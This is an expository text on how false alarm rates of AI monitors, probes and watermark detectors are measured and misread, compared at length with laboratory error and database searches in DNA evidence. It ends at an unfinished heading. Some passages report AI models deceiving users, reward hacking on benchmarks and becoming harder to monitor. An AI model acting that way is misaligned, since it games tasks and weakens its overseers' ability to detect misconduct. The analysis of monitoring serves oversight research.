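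A monitor's overall false alarm rate can change with the mix of traffic, even when the monitor stays the same. For example, a classifier might flag 5% of benign biology requests and 0.02% of other benign requests. If biology makes up 0.5% of benign traffic, the overall false alarm rate is 0.045%. If a new group of customers raises that share to 2%, the rate becomes 0.12%. A developer who publishes separate rates for biology and for everything else gives each customer a figure that depends less on who else uses the service.

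Developers also replace the monitored model every few months. A probe depends on the activations of one particular model, so a new model needs a new probe and a new threshold. A monitor that reads text can stay in place, but its error rates may still change. When the deception monitor's flag rate fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI took this as a fall in deception. The flag rate could also have fallen because the newer model's reasoning set off fewer false alarms or was harder to interpret. Other evidence supports OpenAI's interpretation. The rate of deception fell from 47% to 17% in tests with impossible coding tasks, and from 61% to 11% in tests with broken browsing tools.

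*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI acknowledging that GPT-6 Astra, a model from 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessors. The company warned that further declines in monitorability could soon leave it with "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. An operator can try to recover the lost detections by lowering the monitor's threshold, but that raises the false alarm rate, so the earlier figure no longer applies.

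The developer can also retune the monitor without changing the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. A published false alarm rate therefore needs a date and the versions of both the model and the monitor. The direct remedy is to recalibrate on recent sessions of the same kind. Between calibrations, a sudden change in the weekly flag rate is a useful warning, but it does not show whether the users, the model or the monitor caused it.

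### How label errors limit the rates that anyone can measure

Counting a monitor's false alarms requires deciding which items were innocent, and that decision often depends on the judgement of a person or another model.

The GPT-5 system card reports that, in one category, the monitor flagged gpt-5-thinking more often than o3 because the newer model decided against citing sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI notes that in many of these cases there were no relevant sources to cite. A reviewer who asks whether the model disobeyed an instruction would call such a flag correct, while one who asks whether it misled the user might call it a false alarm. The two reviewers would therefore calculate different false alarm rates from the same flags.

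Wrong labels also limit how low a rate a test can show. If some items in the "innocent" set are really misbehaviour, the monitor will catch many of them, and the test will count those correct flags as false alarms. When such mistakes are rare,

measured rate ≈ true false alarm rate + share of wrong labels × detection rate

Suppose a company tests its monitor on a million sessions labelled harmless, but 500 of them contain misbehaviour that the labellers overlooked. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour flags 400 of those sessions. If it wrongly flags one harmless session in a million, it also raises about one real false alarm. The company counts all 401 flags as false alarms and reports a false alarm rate of about one in 2,500.

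Reviewers can reduce this error by rechecking the flagged sessions, which is far less work than relabelling the whole million. If they mistake 5% of the real misbehaviour for harmless work, 20 of the 400 correct flags still count as false alarms. The measured rate is then about 21 in a million, 21 times the true rate. To bring this error below one in a million, the reviewers would have to mislabel fewer than one in 400 of the correct flags.

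Reviewers can also make the false alarm rate look too low by accepting false flags as real. If 900 of a monitor's 1,000 flags are false and reviewers accept 10% of those 900, they will count 810 false alarms instead of 900. They are more likely to make this mistake when they see the monitor's explanation before forming their own view.

Laboratories rarely publish error rates for their labels, but the GPT-5 system card reports a figure for a related task. OpenAI used a language model with web access to check factual claims, and human checkers agreed with it on 75% of them. If each claim is either right or wrong, one side was wrong in every disagreement, so their error rates add up to at least 25%. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the model tended to correctly identify errors that people had missed. Labels of deception are unlikely to be much more reliable, because checkers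 cannot look up whether a model meant to deceive as they can look up a fact.

Very precise figures deserve scepticism for the same reason. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy. That leaves 466 violations per million outputs, with the last digit of the percentage representing one output in a million. If the labelling process wrongly marked just 0.02% of harmless outputs as violations, about 200 of those 466 would be mistakes. Missed violations would cause an error in the opposite direction. The last two digits are meaningful only if the labelling error rate is lower than almost any human or automated reviewer could achieve.

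Innocent items can also be scarce. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, built probes for reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the runs it examined, across three open models and three benchmarks. At 96%, only 40 in a thousand runs are innocent. Even if a probe flagged none of those 40, its false alarm rate could be as high as 7%. A developer could add innocent runs from easier tasks, but the probe might score them differently from innocent runs on the hard tasks.

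### Messages, sessions and users

A false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per exchange, per session or per user. Suppose that all the flags in Anthropic's 0.05% of exchanges were false alarms, that a session has ten exchanges, and that a user has 100 sessions a year. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in n exchanges is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ, which is about 0.5% for a session and 39% for a user over a year. If they instead all fall on the same few users, who get a flag at every exchange, only 0.05% of users get a false alarm during the year.

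| Unit | Share with a false alarm if flags are independent | Share if the same users get every flag |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Session of 10 exchanges | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| User with 1,000 exchanges a year | 39% | 0.05% |

A million such users would trigger 500,000 false alarms a year in both columns, but these would affect about 390,000 people in one and 500 in the other. The actual number of people affected falls somewhere in between, because a biologist who triggers the classifier once will probably ask similar questions again. A company that can link sessions to accounts can count the affected users directly.

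Conversely, if fallbacks are independent, a fallback in 5% of ten-exchange sessions corresponds to about 0.5% of exchanges. On that assumption, the early figure for Fable 5 was at most about ten times the 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than the 100 times obtained by dividing 5% by 0.05%.

A false alarm rate looks smaller when it is counted in smaller units. Suppose a monitor scores an answer after every token and stops it at the first score above the threshold. If the scores were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.1% on answers of 1,000 tokens would require a rate of about one in a million per token. A seller could truthfully advertise the monitor with either number. The scores of neighbouring tokens are not actually independent. Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's scores over several tokens so that one isolated spike is less likely to cause a false alarm.

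Mixed units can make a monitor look much stronger than it is. The 2% in *AgentDecept* is a share of neutral turns, while the 56.8% is a share of trajectories. Dividing 56.8% by 2% gives an apparent likelihood ratio of 28. But if each innocent trajectory has 20 turns, flags are independent, and one flagged turn is enough to flag the whole trajectory, then 33% of innocent trajectories would be flagged and the likelihood ratio would be only 1.7. At the 1% threshold, 18% of innocent trajectories would be flagged, compared with 18.9% of those with falsification, so a flag would provide almost no evidence. False flags probably cluster in certain trajectories, which would make the probe better than these estimates. A developer has to count the innocent trajectories with at least one flagged turn to measure how much better.

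## Laboratory error in DNA evidence and its counterpart in AI detection

A stated false alarm rate normally applies only when the detector receives the right text, runs as designed and has its result read correctly. But a teacher can upload the wrong student's file, and software can attach a result to the wrong account. When such mistakes are more common than the detector's own false alarms, they limit how much a flag can prove, however small the stated rate is. DNA laboratories faced this problem first, because a random match probability of one in a billion is far smaller than the chance that somebody mixes up two tubes.

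### How laboratories came to report false matches

When DNA evidence was new, some experts testified that a false match was impossible. They counted errors in the test itself but not errors by the people who ran it. Jonathan Koehler, who studies how courts use statistics, called this "a sinister semantic game". Thompson, a lawyer and psychologist who worked on O. J. Simpson's defence, argues that because people always run the test, jurors need to know how often laboratories report false matches, whatever the cause.

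*Error and Exaggeration in the Presentation of DNA Evidence at Trial* (Koehler, 1993) divides the reasoning from a reported DNA match into three questions: whether the match is a true match, whether the suspect is the source of the sample, and whether the suspect committed the crime. The random match probability helps answer only the second.

In 1995 Cellmark Diagnostics, a commercial laboratory, admitted that it had switched samples in a rape case and wrongly reported that the defendant's profile matched DNA from the victim's body. The error was discovered during the trial, and a corrected report stated that the DNA was the victim's own.

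Philadelphia's crime laboratory made a similar mistake in the case of Joseph McNeil. It reported his profile in three samples from a rape victim, and his lawyer could not imagine that all three results were wrong. McNeil denied the crime and refused a favourable plea bargain. After an independent expert noticed discrepancies in the report, the lawyer asked for a sample of McNeil's DNA to run a new test. The laboratory then discovered that it had swapped his reference sample with the victim's. The profile it had labelled as McNeil's was hers, so it appeared in all three samples. Because the three matches came from one mistake, they were no stronger as evidence than a single match.

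A shared cause can produce far more than three false results. Thompson describes how German police searched for a woman whose DNA had turned up at dozens of crime scenes. She worked for a company that made the cotton swabs laboratories used to collect DNA, and her own DNA had contaminated the swabs.

Timothy Durham went to prison because a laboratory misread a DNA test. In 1993 an Oklahoma jury convicted him of raping a young girl, and he was sentenced to 3,000 years. Eleven witnesses placed him at a shooting competition in Dallas at the time, and he had credit-card receipts from that day. The prosecution had the girl's identification, a hair that looked like his, and a DNA match. New tests later excluded him, and he left prison in 1997. The first laboratory had not fully separated the attacker's DNA from the victim's, so their combined genetic variants looked like a single profile that matched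 Durham's.

Known cases like these cannot give an error rate, because laboratories tend to notice only the errors that produce strange results. In Washington State, one laboratory investigated a match because the person it identified would have been a toddler at the time of the crime. Urbaniak, a philosopher who writes about legal evidence, lists 30 errors that a laboratory in Santa Clara County, California, caught between 2003 and 2007. In 14 of them, DNA from the laboratory's staff had contaminated the evidence. An analyst who finds a colleague's profile in a sample knows something has gone wrong, but a false match to a man the police already suspect looks correct. Teachers may likewise recheck a flag on a trusted student's essay but accept one on the essay of a student they already doubt.

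### The dispute over error rates

The two National Research Council committees that reviewed DNA evidence disagreed about how to deal with such errors. The first committee gave its view in *Laboratory Error Rates*, a section of its 1992 report. It had seen results from early proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse samples whose sources the organiser knows. One commercial laboratory reported one false match among 50 samples in each of two tests. It had loaded samples incorrectly in the first test and used a contaminated reagent in the second.

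The committee wanted laboratories to measure their error rates continually through blind tests, in which analysts believe they are working on a real case, and wanted juries to hear the results. For example, if the chance of a coincidental match was one in a million and the laboratory had made one error in 500 tests, the jury should hear both numbers. The committee opposed merging them into one estimate because coincidence and error are different events.

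The second committee rejected error rates in its 1996 report, in the chapter *Ensuring High Standards of Laboratory Performance* (National Academies). It argued that a jury has to decide whether the laboratory made a critical error in the case being tried. The answer depends on the number of samples, the analyst's skill and whether anyone repeated the test, and no simple equation turns these into a probability.

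The committee also thought that an accurate average would require an unrealistic number of tests. Suppose two laboratories both have a true error rate of 0.1%, and each takes 1,000 tests. One makes no errors, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.30% on its error rate. The other makes one error, which gives a limit of 0.47%. A jury might think the first laboratory was significantly better, even though the difference was due to chance. Pooling the results of all laboratories would penalise the careful ones, since in older surveys a small proportion of laboratories had made most of the errors.

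Finally, the committee argued that laboratories correct the mistakes they discover. Cellmark made two false matches in 125 test samples in 1988 and 1989, changed its procedures, and made none in 450 further tests through 1994. The committee therefore considered the combined rate of 2 in 575, or 0.35%, an inappropriate measure of Cellmark's current work.

The later record of 450 tests without an error does show an improvement, because the chance of such a record at the original error rate of 1.6% would have been below 0.1%. But a laboratory with an error rate of 0.35% would also complete 450 tests without an error about one time in five, so the record did not show that Cellmark's rate had fallen below 0.35%. Cellmark made its admission about the switched samples a year later.

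The committee preferred to look for an error directly. It recommended that investigators divide each sample as early as possible and keep part of it, so that an independent laboratory can repeat the test. Thompson replies that a second test reproduces some mistakes, such as contamination or mislabelling that happened before the sample was divided. The first test sometimes uses up the whole sample, and many defendants find it hard to get a second test.

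Lempert (1997), who had served on the 1992 committee, answered the argument about averages in *After the DNA Wars*. He agreed that a laboratory's past error rate is not the probability of error in a given case, but thought the 1996 committee had used the distinction to avoid basic issues. The 1996 committee's own example supported him, because either of its figures, 0.30% or 0.47%, would give jurors a much better idea of a match's value than the tiny random match probability they would otherwise hear.

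*Reference Guide on DNA Identification Evidence*, an older chapter of the American judges' manual by Kaye and Sensabaugh, says that measuring an error rate of 1 in 1,000 accurately would take tens of thousands of tests. Most supporters of using error rates concede that laboratories cannot run that many blind tests, so they propose a cautious upper limit on the error rate instead. A laboratory with no errors in 100 tests would have a limit of almost 3%. Jurors, however, might mistake this limit for an estimate of the actual error rate and count a short but perfect record against the laboratory.

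Both sides are partly right. An average error rate cannot settle a single case, but a juror who hears only the random match probability will in effect assume that laboratories never make mistakes, which neither committee believed. The average is a sensible starting point, which a juror can lower if an independent laboratory repeated the test or raise if the analyst ignored the protocol.

### How error limits the value of a match

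In 2003 Thompson, Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken published a formula for the effect of laboratory error on the likelihood ratio. It uses the random match probability (RMP) and the laboratory's false positive probability (FPP), the chance that it reports a match between samples whose profiles differ.

If the suspect is not the source of the sample, the laboratory can report a match in two ways. The suspect may share the profile by coincidence, with probability RMP, and the laboratory correctly reports that the profiles match. Or the profiles may differ, with probability 1 − RMP, and the laboratory mistakenly reports a match, with probability FPP. The total probability of a reported match is RMP + FPP(1 − RMP).

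If the suspect is the source, the profiles are the same. The formula assumes that the laboratory then always reports a match, so the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio is the second probability divided by the first:

likelihood ratio = 1 / [RMP + FPP(1 − RMP)]

When both probabilities are small, the denominator is roughly their sum, so the larger one mostly determines the result. The effect is greatest when there is little other evidence, as in a "cold hit", where police find a suspect only by searching a DNA database. The table gives the odds that the suspect is the source, assuming prior odds of 1 to 1,000.

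| Laboratory false match probability | RMP of 1 in a billion | RMP of 1 in a million | RMP of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 | 0.91 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.09 to 1 |

If the random match probability is one in a billion, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 reduces the odds that the suspect is the source from 1,000,000:1 to 10:1, a probability of 91%. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 reduces the probability to 50%. A more discriminating test hardly helps, since with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, improving the random match probability from one in a million to one in a billion raises the odds only from 9.9:1 to 10:1.

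The odds after a DNA match depend heavily on the other evidence. If that evidence already puts the odds that the suspect is the source at 2 to 1, a match with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 raises them to about 2,000 to 1.

The error rates in the table are illustrative. Commentators in the 1990s mostly guessed that the true rate was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. A cold hit makes some mistakes less likely, such as switching the suspect's sample with the crime sample, because laboratories usually analysed the two at different times and often in different places, but an analyst could still misread a profile.

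Urbaniak's *False positives* shows that the formula is a special case of a later one by Buckleton, Bright and Taylor (2018), which separates the chance that an error occurs from the chance that the error leads to a reported match. If errors affect 1 case in 1,000 but only a tenth of them produce a match to the suspect, the correct FPP is about 1 in 10,000. A laboratory's total error count can therefore greatly overstate its false match rate.

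### What laboratories have measured since

The Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory where any staff member can report a problem without blame, has published the most detailed error counts. *Framework for Registration, Classification and Evaluation of errors* (Kloosterman, 2014) gives 2,190 reports for 472,127 DNA analyses between 2008 and 2012, or about 0.5%, which is similar to the rates in medical laboratories. Many of the reports concerned clerical errors or problems that staff could still correct.

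In 21 cases, the institute gave the authorities a wrong match or wrongly excluded someone. Fourteen were wrong exclusions, three were wrong matches, and four involved both. Two errors arose while someone was collecting, labelling or storing samples, and six during the analysis. In the other 13, the analysis was correct, but someone evaluated or reported the result incorrectly.

Seven cases with a wrong match in 472,127 analyses is a rate of about 1 in 67,000. The false match probability in the formula has to be calculated from the number of comparisons between samples whose profiles differed, which Kloosterman does not give. He also expects that a significant number of wrong conclusions go undetected. If there were a tenth as many such comparisons as analyses, and the institute discovered only a tenth of its wrong matches, the false match probability would be about 1 in 700.

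The count also depends on how carefully a laboratory looks for errors. Reports of contamination that originated outside the institute rose from 3 in 2008 to 22 in 2012. Better detection probably explains part of the rise, because over the same years the institute collected more reference profiles from people who work at crime scenes and could recognise their DNA.

The Dutch researchers published these numbers but agree with the 1996 committee on individual cases. *Error rates in forensic DNA analysis* (2014), by Kloosterman, Sjerps and Quak, calls the averages useful for improving quality but "irrelevant in the context of a particular case". It recommends estimating the probability of an undetected error in the case at hand, and says laboratories should report it separately from the match probability if the court asks or there are signs of an error.

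American laboratories rarely publish such figures, according to a 2016 review of forensic science by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Publishing them can draw criticism. After the Dutch institute released its counts, the press reported "hundreds of errors" and politicians demanded an explanation.

PCAST accepted DNA analysis as valid for samples from one person and simple mixtures from two people, but concluded that even in these cases human error is much more likely than a coincidental match. It wanted experts to disclose whether they had known facts about the case that might influence them and, on request, to provide all information about quality problems in their laboratory.

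The council was more critical of the analysis of complex mixtures, where analysts have to judge which variants belong to whom. In a Georgia rape case, two analysts who knew that another suspect had implicated the defendant concluded that he could not be excluded as a contributor to the mixture. In a later study, 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case reviewed the same mixture. One agreed, four found the evidence inconclusive and 12 excluded him. Because only two analysts had the background information, the study is better evidence that experts disagree than that the information biased the first two.

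The calculated probability can itself be wrong. When Texas laboratories changed how they calculated statistics for DNA mixtures, the probability in one case went from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36.

Ordinary proficiency tests do little to fill the gap. The president of the main company that sells them told the National Commission on Forensic Science that "easy tests are favored by the community", and the company warns against using its results to estimate error rates. Judicature's *How trial judges should think about forensic science evidence* therefore tells judges that no studies have shown that competent DNA examiners make false matches less than once in a million. *PCAST recommends more forensic science* (2016) reports that, as a remedy, the council recommended that the FBI laboratory routinely mix blind tests into its casework.

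### The formula applied to a flag

A detector's flag also depends on a process, which runs from collecting the text to telling someone the result. Let α be the nominal false alarm rate and D the detection rate of the whole process. Let e be the process error rate, meaning the chance that a mistake produces a reported flag on an innocent item that the detector would otherwise have passed. The same reasoning as for DNA then gives

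likelihood ratio = D / [α + e(1 − α)]

The detection rate replaces the 1 in the DNA formula because detectors miss many of the items they look for. For a watermark flag at a p-value of one in a million, the likelihood ratio could be as high as a million if nobody made mistakes, but a process error rate of 1 in 1,000 limits it to about 1,000. The table shows the likelihood ratios for a detection rate of 80%.

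| Nominal false alarm rate | No process errors | Process errors of 1 in 10,000 | Process errors of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 79 | 73 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 727 |
| 1 in a million | 800,000 | 7,921 | 799 |

Process errors therefore matter little for a style-based detector with a false alarm rate of 1%, but they cause most of the false alarms from a watermark detector with a nominal rate of one in a million. A stricter threshold can make a flag less informative. With process errors of 1 in 1,000, suppose a developer lowers the nominal rate from 1 in 10,000 to one in a million and the detection rate falls from 80% to 70%. The likelihood ratio drops from 727 to 699, and the detector misses more AI text.

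### Process errors in AI detection

Checking the wrong file is the counterpart of a sample switch. A teacher might upload one student's essay under another's name, or a monitor might flag a session by someone else using the account. The detector can be right about the text while the report accuses the wrong person. Neither the tests of essay detectors nor the production figures for monitors measure how often this happens.

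Headers and essay questions left in a file can also cause flags. When Isley and colleagues removed this text, 865 admissions essays, about 2.3% of the total, lost their AI label. That share is several times GPTZero's false alarm rate on the pre-ChatGPT essays under the strictest rule, though it is not itself a false alarm rate, because some of those applicants may have used AI.

Using the wrong watermark key causes misses, not false alarms, so it lowers D and leaves e unchanged. Using the wrong version of a style-based detector or a monitor is more dangerous, because a threshold chosen for one version's scores may be far too low for another's and cause false alarms. If an operator makes this mistake in one batch out of 1,000 and the detector flags everything in that batch, the average process error rate is 1 in 1,000, but all those affected are in the same batch.

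Software can also fail by returning the previous document's result or by skipping the step that discards repeated phrases. Tests on known texts catch such faults if the developer runs them on the system that customers use rather than a laboratory copy. For Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the 0.05% flag rate in production is also an upper limit on the rate of false flags from software faults, but it does not cover mistakes that people make after a flag.

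People may then misread the output, for example by treating the label "mixed" as proof that AI wrote an essay. In the admissions study, reading the label this way raised Pangram's false alarm rate more than tenfold. The study did not measure how often teachers or admissions officers make this mistake. In the Dutch data, 13 of 21 serious errors arose after a correct analysis, which suggests that this stage deserves more attention than it gets.

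Finally, someone may deliberately make innocent work look marked or suspicious, and no count of accidental errors includes that risk.

### Repeat checks and blind submissions

Repeating a check is easier for text than for DNA, because testing a file does not use it up. A second person can fetch the original submission, confirm the name on it, run the detector again and read the output without knowing the first result. This catches a wrong upload, a temporary software fault or a misread label. It does not catch a mistake in the original record, such as an essay that the submission system stored under the wrong name. The detector will also normally repeat its own false alarms.

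Even a few shared errors greatly reduce the benefit of a second check. If each check is wrong once in 100 cases and the errors are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of the first check's errors would recur in any second check, both are wrong about once in 900 cases.

To learn how often the whole process fails, a university could adapt the 1992 committee's proposal. Student volunteers would write essays under supervision, and the academic integrity office would submit them through the normal system. Teachers would not know which essays were tests. The office would track each test essay and step in if a teacher was ready to make an accusation.

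Human-written essays chosen at random would rarely test what teachers do with a flag, because at a false alarm rate of 1%, 300 essays produce only about three flags. The office should therefore add human-written essays with detector results that are easy to misread, such as a "mixed" label, and report them separately. It also needs some AI-written essays to measure the detection rate. The 1992 committee similarly warned that testing laboratories with pure blood would make their error rate look too low, and that testing them mainly with rare and very difficult samples would make it look too high.

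A company that monitors AI agents could test its reviewers by adding recorded harmless sessions to their queue. It would have to keep these sessions out of users' records and out of the training data for later monitors, just as DNA laboratories must keep test profiles out of criminal databases. Lempert thought laboratories would be tempted to tell analysts which samples were tests, because they could lose business over a single error. Detector makers have the same incentive, so a customer or an outside body should run the tests.

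Cost was one obstacle to blind testing of DNA laboratories. A 2001 study for the US Justice Department estimated that two blind tests a year at each of 150 laboratories would cost between $450,000 and about $3 million, or roughly $1,500 to $10,000 per test. Kaye and Sensabaugh report that the advisory panel found blind testing possible but "fraught with problems" and recommended deferring it. Testing AI detectors with disguised essays requires no police officers or invented crimes, so it should cost much less, but it still takes teachers' time.

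That time limits how low an error rate a university can demonstrate. By the 3/n rule, if 300 innocent essays lead to no wrongful accusations, the university can be 95% confident that the process error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 essays. The university could test the automated steps on millions of files, but this would not reduce the uncertainty about the human steps. With only 300 blind submissions, it could not demonstrate a likelihood ratio above about 100, even for a watermark with a proven false alarm rate of one in a million.

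## Counting how many comparisons were made

A false alarm rate describes one comparison, such as one essay checked against one watermark key. An investigation may make many comparisons and act on any positive result, so its chance of a false alarm can be much higher. If each comparison has a false alarm rate of a and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n comparisons is, as for a monitor's exchanges,

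1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

At a rate of 1%, ten comparisons give a 9.6% chance of a false alarm, and 100 give 63%.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the target rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 1% over 100 comparisons, an investigator flags only results that pass a threshold of 0.01%. This works even if the errors are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. However, the stricter threshold makes the detector miss more of what it is meant to detect.

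The arithmetic is simple, but people disagree about which comparisons to count and when the count matters. Statisticians and courts argued about this for years after police began searching DNA databases for suspects.

### The search that found John Puckett

In 1972 someone murdered Diana Sylvester, a nurse in San Francisco. Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010) describes how police reopened the case in 2003 and compared degraded DNA from a semen sample with California's database of 338,000 convicted offenders. The search produced one match, John Puckett, who had not been a suspect. He had been in prison for sexual assaults committed in the 1970s, but no other physical evidence linked him to the murder. A full profile then covered 13 chromosome locations (loci), but the laboratory had clear results for only five and a half, so the random match probability was 1 in 1.1 million,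 far higher than for a full profile.

Puckett's lawyers wanted to give the jury a second number, one in three, which they got by multiplying 1 in 1.1 million by 338,000 and rounding the result, 0.31. The judge called it "essentially irrelevant" and excluded it, along with any mention of the database search. The jury convicted Puckett in 2008.

The 0.31 is the number of matches to expect, on average, if nobody in the database left the sample. The chance of at least one match is slightly lower:

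1 − (1 − 1/1,100,000)^338,000 = 26%

Washington Monthly called one in three the actual chance of a false match in Puckett's case. The 31% and 26% figures both describe what a search would turn up if the killer were not in the database, so neither is the probability that Puckett was innocent. The 1 in 1.1 million figure is also easy to misread. *DNA Matches and Statistics* points out that a profile that rare would fit about 6,000 people worldwide.

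Coincidental matches do occur with partial DNA profiles. In 2004 Chicago detectives searched the Illinois database for a six-locus profile from a burglary and got a match to a woman who had been in jail when the burglary happened.

### How much a database match proves

The 1992 committee of the National Research Council proposed using a few loci to search the DNA database and a second set to test the person found. The jury would hear only the match probability for the second set, which the search could not have affected. The 1996 committee thought this would often be impractical. Searching on a few loci might produce several suspects, while searching on many might leave too few loci for the second test, especially if the sample was small.

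The second committee compared a search to tossing coins. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is about one in a million, so a single such result suggests that the coins are biased. But anyone who keeps repeating the experiment will eventually see 20 heads. The National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, the relevant chapter of the committee's report, therefore recommended multiplying the random match probability by the number of profiles searched. It also advised police who instead collect samples from a group of possible suspects to test the whole group, even after finding a match.

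The statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly argued that searching a database does not weaken a match. As Kaye explains, the court needs to know whether the matching person is the source, not how often searches of innocent databases produce matches. The search also excludes everyone else in the database. If a database contained the whole population and only one person matched, the evidence against that person would be very strong.

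Puckett's case illustrates the argument if we ignore laboratory error. Suppose that 2 million men could have left the sample, that they include all 338,000 people in the database, and that each is equally likely to be the source before the search. The search rules out everyone in the database except Puckett, which leaves about 1,662,000 men outside it. On average, 1.51 of those men would share the profile by chance. The odds that Puckett is the source are therefore 1 to 1.51, or a probability of 40%. If police had picked Puckett at random and tested only him, the probability would be 35%. The search makes the match slightly stronger evidence, but the case against him is still weak because there were 2 million possible sources to begin with.

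The 1996 committee's multiplication leads to the same result if it is used to answer the question it fits:

| Question | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Puckett the source? | 1 to 2,000,000 | 1,320,000 | 0.66 |
| Is the source somewhere in the database? | 338,000 to 1,662,000 | 1/0.31, or 3.3 | 0.66 |

The two questions become the same after the search, because Puckett is the only person in the database who could still be the source. Combining the ratio of 3.3 with Puckett's own prior odds of 1 to 2,000,000 counts the size of the database against the match twice. Someone who hears only "1 in 1.1 million" may forget how low the prior odds were.

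Balding and Donnelly are therefore right about the evidence against one person. The multiplied figure is more useful for deciding how to run a database, because it estimates how often searches will match an innocent person when the source is not in the database. Even then it can be too high because, as Kaye and Sensabaugh note, a database includes people who could not have committed the crime, such as those who were in prison at the time.

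Courts have generally let juries hear the random match probability without multiplying it by the number of profiles searched. In *People v. Nelson*, a leading 2008 case in the Supreme Court of California, that probability was 1 in 930 sextillion, so it would still have been negligible if multiplied by a million profiles. In 2020 the same court suggested that the multiplied figure might be admissible when a profile is relatively common. Kaye reports that statisticians consider the mathematics settled but still disagree about which figures to present.

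A weaker defence of the unmultiplied figure, from an archived training page of the US National Institute of Justice, is that police use the database match only to justify taking a new sample from the suspect, so the later test is a one-to-one comparison. But if the first match was a coincidence, a new sample tested at the same loci will match again. The new test can catch a mistake in the database record, but detecting a coincidence requires testing additional loci. In Puckett's case nobody could do this, because the laboratory had used up the crime-scene sample.

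### The Arizona matches

A different kind of search seemed to show that the match probabilities themselves were wrong. In 2001 Kathryn Troyer, an analyst at Arizona's state crime laboratory, noticed that two felons, one black and one white, matched at nine of 13 loci. The FBI put the odds of such a match between unrelated people at 1 in 113 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI resists scrutiny of ‘matches’* (2008), a later court-ordered search found 144 pairs in the state's database that matched at nine or more loci. The FBI then tried to stop similar searches elsewhere, but courts in Illinois and Maryland ordered them.

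Troyer's search compared every profile with every other. DNA-VIEW's *Arizona DNA Database Matches* reports that the database held 65,493 profiles, which form 65,493 × 65,492 / 2, or about 2.14 billion, pairs. Each pair could match at any nine of the 13 loci, and there are 715 ways to choose nine, so the search had about 1.5 trillion opportunities to find a nine-locus match.

A rough calculation shows how many matches to expect. *DNA Matching and the Birthday Paradox* (2008) suggests a 7.5% chance that two unrelated people match at any one locus. If loci are independent, the expected number of pairs that match at exactly k loci is

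2.14 billion × C(13, k) × 0.075^k × 0.925^(13 − k)

| Matching loci | Pairs found | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 122 | 84 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.0008 |

Chance can explain most of the nine-locus matches. Raising the assumed rate slightly, from 7.5% to 7.8%, raises the expected number from 84 to 118. But it raises the expected number of ten-locus matches only to four, so it doesn't explain the 20 that Troyer found. Relatives are a likely explanation, since they share much more of their DNA, and the pairs that matched at 11 and 12 loci turned out to be related. Steven Myers, an analyst at the California Department of Justice, calculated that about 100 of the 144 matches should be expected. The biologist Laurence Mueller maintained that the excess was hard to reconcile with the standard model.

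The same rough calculation predicts about 980 matching pairs for the Illinois database of about 220,000 profiles, where the search found 903. The best check comes from New Zealand, where researchers identified the people behind the matches. They compared 10,907 profiles at six loci, which gave 59 million pairs, and expected about one match. They found ten, but eight were pairs of twins or brothers and one was a man who had given samples under two names. Only one pair appeared to be unrelated, as predicted.

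The Arizona result therefore does not show that an ordinary search is likely to find the wrong person. A search for one nine-locus profile involves 65,493 comparisons, not 1.5 trillion. If the chance of a coincidental match at each locus is 7.5%, the chance that the whole search produces a coincidental match is about 1 in 200,000.

### One text and many watermark keys

A teacher who does not know which AI model might have written an essay has to check it against every provider's watermark key. With 20 providers and a false alarm rate of 1% for each key, a human-written essay has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. This assumes the errors are independent, which should be close to true because providers draw their keys separately and the same text gets unrelated scores under unrelated keys. Each old key adds another comparison, so a provider that changes its key every month and checks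 the last two years' keys makes 24 comparisons, which gives a 21% chance of a false alarm from that provider alone.

Such checks are likely to become more common, because an EU code of practice asks providers to make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). A service that sends each text to 20 detectors and reports any flag makes 20 comparisons, even if the user sees only one result.

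The DNA dispute helps decide whether the number of keys matters. A teacher usually wants to know whether any AI model wrote the essay, which resembles asking whether the source is anywhere in the database. Suppose each detector catches 80% of its own provider's texts and, if AI wrote the essay, all 20 providers are equally likely. A flag under exactly one key then has a likelihood ratio of only about 4 for AI authorship, compared with 80 for a check against a single key. The ratio is lower because the flag is strong evidence for only one provider, which accounted for a twentieth of the prior probability that AI wrote the essay. If the teacher already knows the student could have used only that provider, the ratio is 80 again.

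The Bonferroni correction restores most of the lost evidence. Each detector would use a false alarm rate of 0.05%, which keeps the total for 20 keys below 1%. For SynthID-Text's basic detector with 30 layers and 256 tokens, this raises the threshold from 51.3% ones to 51.9%. If the detection rate falls from 80% to 70% as a result, a flag under one key has a likelihood ratio of about 70. With a valid rate of one in a million per key, 20 keys would give only one false alarm in 50,000 texts, so the number of keys would not be a concern.

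### Watermarks that identify the user

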